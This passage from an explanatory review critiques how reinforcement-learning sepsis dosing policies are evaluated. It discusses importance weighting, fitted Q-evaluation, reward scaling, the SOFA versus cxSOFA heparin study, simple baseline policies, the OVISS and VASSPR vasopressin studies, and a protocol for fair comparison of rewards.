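A policy that recommends only one dose at each step makes the problem worse, because one mismatch with the clinician's dose reduces a patient's weight to zero. Even if the policy agrees with clinicians at 90% of steps, only about 15% of 18-step records match throughout. Researchers can give the other doses a small probability to keep more patients, but they are then evaluating a slightly different policy.

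Two rewards can also lead to policies that match the treatments given to different patients. If the estimate for the SOFA policy depends on one group of 20 patients and the estimate for the cxSOFA policy depends on another, the difference between the estimates may only reflect who was in each group.

The clinicians' probabilities are estimates too. If clinicians chose a dose 4% of the time but the probability is estimated at 1% using a model of their behaviour, the ratio for that step is four times too large. Luo and colleagues found that the model's largest errors tended to occur at small probabilities, which have the most influence on the weights. They tried to correct the probabilities with a standard calibration method, but this made the largest weights even larger.

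### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation learns a Q-function for the new policy instead of weighting patients. It uses the Q-learning equation with the policy's own next dose in place of the best one:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · Q(s′, the dose the policy recommends in s′) ].

The program uses all the recorded steps to update its estimates until they settle. It then averages the Q-values of the recommended first doses across patients.

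The method uses every record, even if the clinician chose a different dose from the policy's, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample. But like Q-learning, it has to estimate values for doses with few examples, and any errors carry back to earlier steps. The confidence interval can therefore be narrow even though the value is wrong.

Luo and colleagues describe a simpler version, the direct method, which uses the Q-function for clinicians' treatment. It estimates the result of following the new policy for one step and then returning to clinicians' treatment. Doubly robust evaluation combines a Q-function with importance weights. In theory, its estimate is accurate if either the Q-function or the model of clinicians' choices is correct, but in sepsis both may be wrong.

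### Returns from different rewards

Suppose clinicians' treatment leads to 85% survival and a new policy raises this to 87%. The size of the improvement depends on how the reward is written:

| Reward for survival and death | Clinicians' return | New policy's return | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −100 | 70 | 74 | 5.7% |
| +1 and 0 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 2.4% |
| 0 and −1 | −0.15 | −0.13 | 13.3% |

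All three rows describe the same two extra survivors per 100 patients. If the reward includes SOFA or lactate terms, the return can also rise without any change in survival. A higher return under cxSOFA than under SOFA therefore gives no information about which policy is better.

Scoring both policies with one of the two rewards gives an unfair advantage to the policy trained on that reward. The comparison needs a common outcome that matters to patients, such as survival to 90 days. Tan and colleagues compared their discharge-summary reward with three others this way, using deaths and days free of organ support.

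The reward also affects how accurate the evaluation is. Luo and colleagues found that under the survival reward (±100) and the SOFA-lactate reward (±15), the Q-function's largest errors occurred where it predicted high returns, and they concluded that it had not properly learned who would survive. The NEWS2 reward, which has no large terminal reward, didn't show this pattern. If researchers evaluate each policy with its own reward, one estimate may be much less reliable than the other.

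### SOFA against cxSOFA

Liu and colleagues compared the two scores on dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Their study included 5,896 patients with sepsis after surgery and allowed one of five dose levels every four hours. They trained four neural-network algorithms with each score, and a table of Q-values with SOFA only.

To evaluate a policy, they selected the records in which the clinician's dose had matched its recommendation for more than 70% of the time. They then calculated the death rate and average hospital stay in this matched group:

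| Algorithm | Mortality, SOFA | Mortality, cxSOFA | p-value | Days in hospital, SOFA | Days in hospital, cxSOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of Q-values | 1.35% | | | 10.45 | |
| Deep Q-network | 1.37% | 1.13% | 0.0489 | 10.18 | 8.08 |
| Double deep Q-network | 1.26% | 1.07% | 0.0467 | 8.02 | 9.85 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.26% | 0.94% | 0.0254 | 10.89 | 10.55 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 1.17% | 0.74% | 0.0125 | 9.92 | 9.42 |
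| All clinicians' treatment | 1.83% | | | 11.11 | |

Mortality was lower with cxSOFA for all four algorithms. Liu and colleagues conclude that the continuous score improves the policies and that the best one reduces mortality by 60%, from 1.83% to 0.74%. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the four comparisons use the same patients, so they aren't independent evidence. The results for hospital stay are mixed, and the double deep Q-network's matched group stayed almost two days longer under cxSOFA.

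Liu and colleagues changed both the state and the reward, so better information about the patient could explain the whole difference. Two more versions, one with a cxSOFA state and a SOFA reward and one with a SOFA state and a cxSOFA reward, would have separated the two effects.

The p-values are also weak support. With four comparisons, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.0125. The smallest p-value just reaches this threshold, and the other three do not. Liu and colleagues also examined seven matching thresholds between 50% and 90%, and these results are for the 70% threshold. If they chose 70% after seeing the results, the p-values are too low.

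### Why matching patients can look healthier

Matched groups can differ in mortality even if the treatment has no effect. Suppose 8,000 patients have a 0.5% risk of death and 2,000 have a 7% risk, whatever dose of heparin they receive. Doctors give the low-risk patients routine doses, which match the policy in 60% of cases. They keep adjusting the dose for the high-risk patients because of bleeding or further surgery, and only 10% of these match:

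| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 180 | 1.80% |
| Matched group | 5,000 | 38 | 0.76% |

This almost exactly matches the fall in mortality that Liu and colleagues report for their best policy. They compared the groups' raw death rates, so differences in severity between the groups could have caused the fall.

Short records are also more likely to match by chance. If a policy agrees with the clinician half the time at random, a four-step record has a 31% chance of matching at more than 70% of its steps, while a 30-step record has less than a 1% chance. The matched group may have shorter stays simply because short stays are easier to match.

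The same problem arises with VentPilot, a reinforcement learning system for ventilator settings. Patients whose care resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in a group of 283 in Seoul and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Although the study weighted its comparison, Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) calls these results associations because nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot.

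### Patient counts and missing deaths

The baseline mortality of 1.83% is surprisingly low. Liu and colleagues' own table of patients who had abdominal surgery, the group used for training and validation, reports 90-day mortality of 22.5% in MIMIC-IV and 14.7% in eICU. The patient numbers don't agree either:

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal surgery, according to the text | 3,879 | 133 |
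| Other surgery, according to the text | 516 | 1,368 |
| Abdominal surgery, implied by the patient table | About 560 | About 1,868 |

The last row follows from the table's counts and percentages. For example, the table lists 964 women from eICU, who can't all belong to a group of 133 patients. The four numbers in the text do add up to 5,896, so the table may describe a different selection of patients.

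Some of the mortality gap could come from deaths after discharge, which count towards 90-day mortality but fall outside the treatment record. Splitting long records into segments could explain much of the rest. The table lists 399 deaths among roughly 2,430 patients, or 16.4%. If each patient's record were split into nine segments on average and only the last could end in death, 1.8% of segments would end in death. Liu and colleagues say they split only extremely long records, so this explanation is possible but not established.

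If the rates do count segments, the comparison is also flawed because early segments of a long stay can't end in death. A policy that matches clinicians better early in the stay would therefore appear to save lives.

The p-values also suggest that the test did not count each patient as one observation. In an ordinary test of two separate groups, a difference between 1.17% and 0.74% would need about 6,400 records in each group to give a p-value of 0.0125, and the whole study had fewer patients than that. With 400 patients in each group, which is plausible for a validation set of about 800, the difference would amount to fewer than two deaths. The test may have treated segments from the same patient, or repeated training runs, as independent observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

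### The treatment comparison matrix

Liu and colleagues also propose a way to judge a policy when few patients die. They call a record good if the severity score improved at enough of its steps, and bad otherwise. They then measure how similar the clinicians' doses were to the policy's recommended doses and to the doses it ranked lowest. For conservative Q-learning with cxSOFA, the matrix is:

| | Recommended doses | Lowest-ranked doses |
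|---|---|---|
| Good records | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Bad records | 0.33 | 0.31 |

A useful policy should have high values at the top left and bottom right. The top row looks good, but in the bottom row, clinicians' doses in bad records were no closer to the lowest-ranked doses than to the recommended ones. Liu and colleagues' summary score for comparing policies still ranks this policy first, and the score's formula omits the 0.33.

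The definition of a good record is also inconsistent. In the text, the score must fall at a step, but the formula also counts steps where it stays the same. If SOFA falls at two steps, rises at one and stays the same at seven, the share of good steps is 20% under the text's rule and 90% under the formula. SOFA stays unchanged more often than cxSOFA, so the choice of rule affects the two scores differently. Under either rule, the matrix measures agreement with changes in the score, so it is a poor test of whether that score is a good reward.

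### When random doses beat clinicians

Simple policies that nobody would use on patients can show whether an evaluation method works. Luo and colleagues included several, such as random doses, no drugs and maximum doses, in a study of more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III. These are some of their estimates for the full test set under the NEWS2 reward, where values closer to zero are better:

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
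|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

The clinicians' actual return was −4.39. Under weighted importance sampling, random doses appear better than both the clinicians and conservative Q-learning, and another simple rule, which Luo and colleagues call the weight policy, has the best estimate, at −3.78. Doubly robust evaluation makes every policy look far better than the clinicians and ranks maximum doses second. A return of −0.14 over a whole stay would require almost normal vital signs throughout and hardly any deaths.

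The deep Q-network shows that a good estimate can be misleading. Its value is close to the best in both columns, but its agreement with clinicians' doses was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation policy. Three different policies (no drugs, batch-constrained Q-learning and one that alternates doses) all had an estimated value of exactly −4.58, which suggests that the same few patients determined all three estimates.

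The failure depended partly on the reward, since the reinforcement learning algorithms generally did better than the simple policies under the survival reward. But after calibration, Luo and colleagues found simple policies that beat the clinicians under every reward. They argue that researchers should re-examine how they use reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, and should always compare it with simple policies and an imitation of clinicians.

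Some results were more favourable. In patients whose NEWS2 score fell quickly but fluctuated, conservative Q-learning had an estimated return of −1.90, compared with −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for clinicians. However, this group is defined by what happened during treatment, so a doctor could not identify these patients in advance.

Researchers can check evaluation methods in a simulator by running each policy on new simulated patients and comparing its true return with the estimate. *EpiCare*, a simulated benchmark for long-term care, tests five common off-policy evaluation methods and five offline algorithms. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* reports that conclusions about a policy depend on how researchers evaluate it, including whether they measure safety as well as effectiveness and whether the timing of decisions is fixed.

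### Changing one reading at a time

A researcher can also test a policy without estimating its value, by changing a patient's readings and checking how the recommended dose responds. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested two policies for MIMIC-III patients this way, judging the responses against the international sepsis guidelines. A decision transformer lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, which contradicts the guidelines. A policy that combined conservative Q-learning with limits on unsafe doses responded consistently.

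When doctors and families decide to stop intensive treatment, a dying patient's lactate may rise while the doctors withdraw vasopressors. A program that copies this pattern could recommend withdrawing vasopressors from a patient who still has a chance of recovery. Ren and Liao call this fault toxic mimicry. Fitted Q-evaluation and measures of agreement with clinicians can miss it because the pattern is present in the records.

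Researchers could use the same method to compare rewards. For example, they could lower a patient's platelet count from 101 to 99 and check whether the policy changes the heparin dose, then do the same with a fall from 149 to 102. A policy trained on cxSOFA should respond more to the larger fall. This test would show whether the smoother reward changes the policy as intended, but not whether patients benefit. Changing one reading alone can also produce combinations of values that rarely occur in real patients.

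### From hospital records to trials

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is among the largest tests of a learned sepsis policy, though it is retrospective. The researchers trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Each hour, the policy decides whether to start vasopressin in a patient already receiving norepinephrine. Its reward combines death in hospital with lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose.

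The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of the outside patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min compared with 0.37). Patients whose care followed the policy had lower odds of death, but the result depended on the reward and other settings:

| Analysis | Odds of death when care followed the policy | 95% confidence interval |
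|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | × 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Pennsylvania patients, adjusted for ICU and hospital | × 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | × 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Equal weights for all parts of the reward | Not significant | |
| Two-hour steps | Not significant | |

The result with equal weights may mean that the apparent benefit depends on one arbitrary choice of weights. But *ABC'S of AI* points out that equal weights make death count for less, so one would expect a worse policy. It recommends a version in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

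Kalimouttou and colleagues also report that the policy's estimated return was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (confidence interval 15 to 52). The difference was 29 points for the mortality part of the reward alone. These points can't be on the original reward scale, so readers can't convert them into lives saved. About 41% of the outside patients died, so with a penalty of 20 per death, preventing every death would raise the average return by only about 8.

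An unmeasured difference between patients could explain the lower mortality. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a factor could do this if it were linked to both following the policy and surviving by a ratio of about 1.46 each. By the same formula, a ratio of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly have an effect this large.

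The randomised evidence is less favourable. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review for intensive-care doctors, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in deaths. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer trial, VASSPR, which tests when to start the drug. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch every month between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and starting it at 0.4 µg/kg/min. The order of the two strategies is random, and the main outcome is death within 28 days.

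According to *Septischer Schock* (2026), a Deutsches Ärzteblatt news report of 19 November, earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This finding may come from VASSPR, and it would count against the OVISS policy, which also favours earlier use. Because the policy recommends the drug for 87% of patients, most of any benefit would have to come from starting it earlier rather than from choosing who receives it. But VASSPR could reliably detect only a large fall in mortality, of about 5.4 percentage points or more, and it compares two fixed thresholds, not a learned policy.

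Another trial concerns the choice between fluids and vasopressors, which the AI Clinician also addressed. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial* (St Emlyn's) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to either limited fluid and early vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The researchers measured days alive and out of hospital up to day 90. Such a trial can test a general preference for less fluid, but it can't test doses chosen for each patient or the reward used to choose them.

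In *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six written cases with AI advice in different formats. The advice did not significantly affect the quality of their decisions, but the decisions moved towards it. If doctors also move towards AI advice at the bedside, a policy trained on a faulty reward could influence treatment even when they have the final say.

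### A protocol for comparing two rewards

A fair test of SOFA against cxSOFA, or of any two rewards, could follow these steps:

1. **Change only the reward.** Both programs should receive the same continuous readings, patients, time steps, discount factor and algorithm. Both rewards should treat death and the final score in the same way, so that smoothness is the only difference. The designer also has to put the rewards on a similar scale. In conservative Q-learning, doubling every reward halves the relative strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to clinicians' practice. Training each version at least ten times from different random starting points shows how much the results vary by chance.

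2. **Fix the outcome beforehand.** The researchers should write down one main outcome, such as death within 90 days, along with the evaluation method and the smallest difference that would matter. If they also count days free of organ support, they need a rule for patients who die. VASSPR, for example, gives a patient who dies within 28 days a value of −1 for days free of dialysis, which is worse than 28 days on dialysis.

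3. **Include simple policies.** These should include random doses, no drugs, maximum doses, the most common dose and an imitation of clinicians. If random or maximum doses appear to beat the clinicians, the evaluation method has failed and its ranking of the two rewards is worthless. Running the whole procedure in a simulator first shows whether it can identify the better of two policies when the answer is known.

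4. **Report the effective sample size.** Each estimate needs its effective sample size and the share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest patient. To compare the two policies, the researchers should repeatedly resample the patients and recalculate both estimates from each sample, because errors that affect both policies then partly cancel. Even so, the data may be too few. Reliably detecting a rise in survival from 85% to 87% in two separate groups takes about 4,700 patients in each, far more than the few dozen effective patients behind some published estimates.

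5. **Examine the disagreements.** If the two policies recommend the same dose at 95% of steps, the choice of reward can only matter at the other 5%. Clinicians can review a sample of these steps without knowing which policy made which recommendation. They should look separately at steps where a SOFA cut-off, a new blood test or a change in vasopressor dose explains the difference.

6. **Validate at another hospital.** The researchers should apply both policies there without retraining and keep the same main outcome. They do need a new model of clinicians' choices for the importance weights, because a dose that is routine in Boston may be rare elsewhere. If the order of the two rewards reverses at the second hospital, the first result may have reflected local habits or chance.
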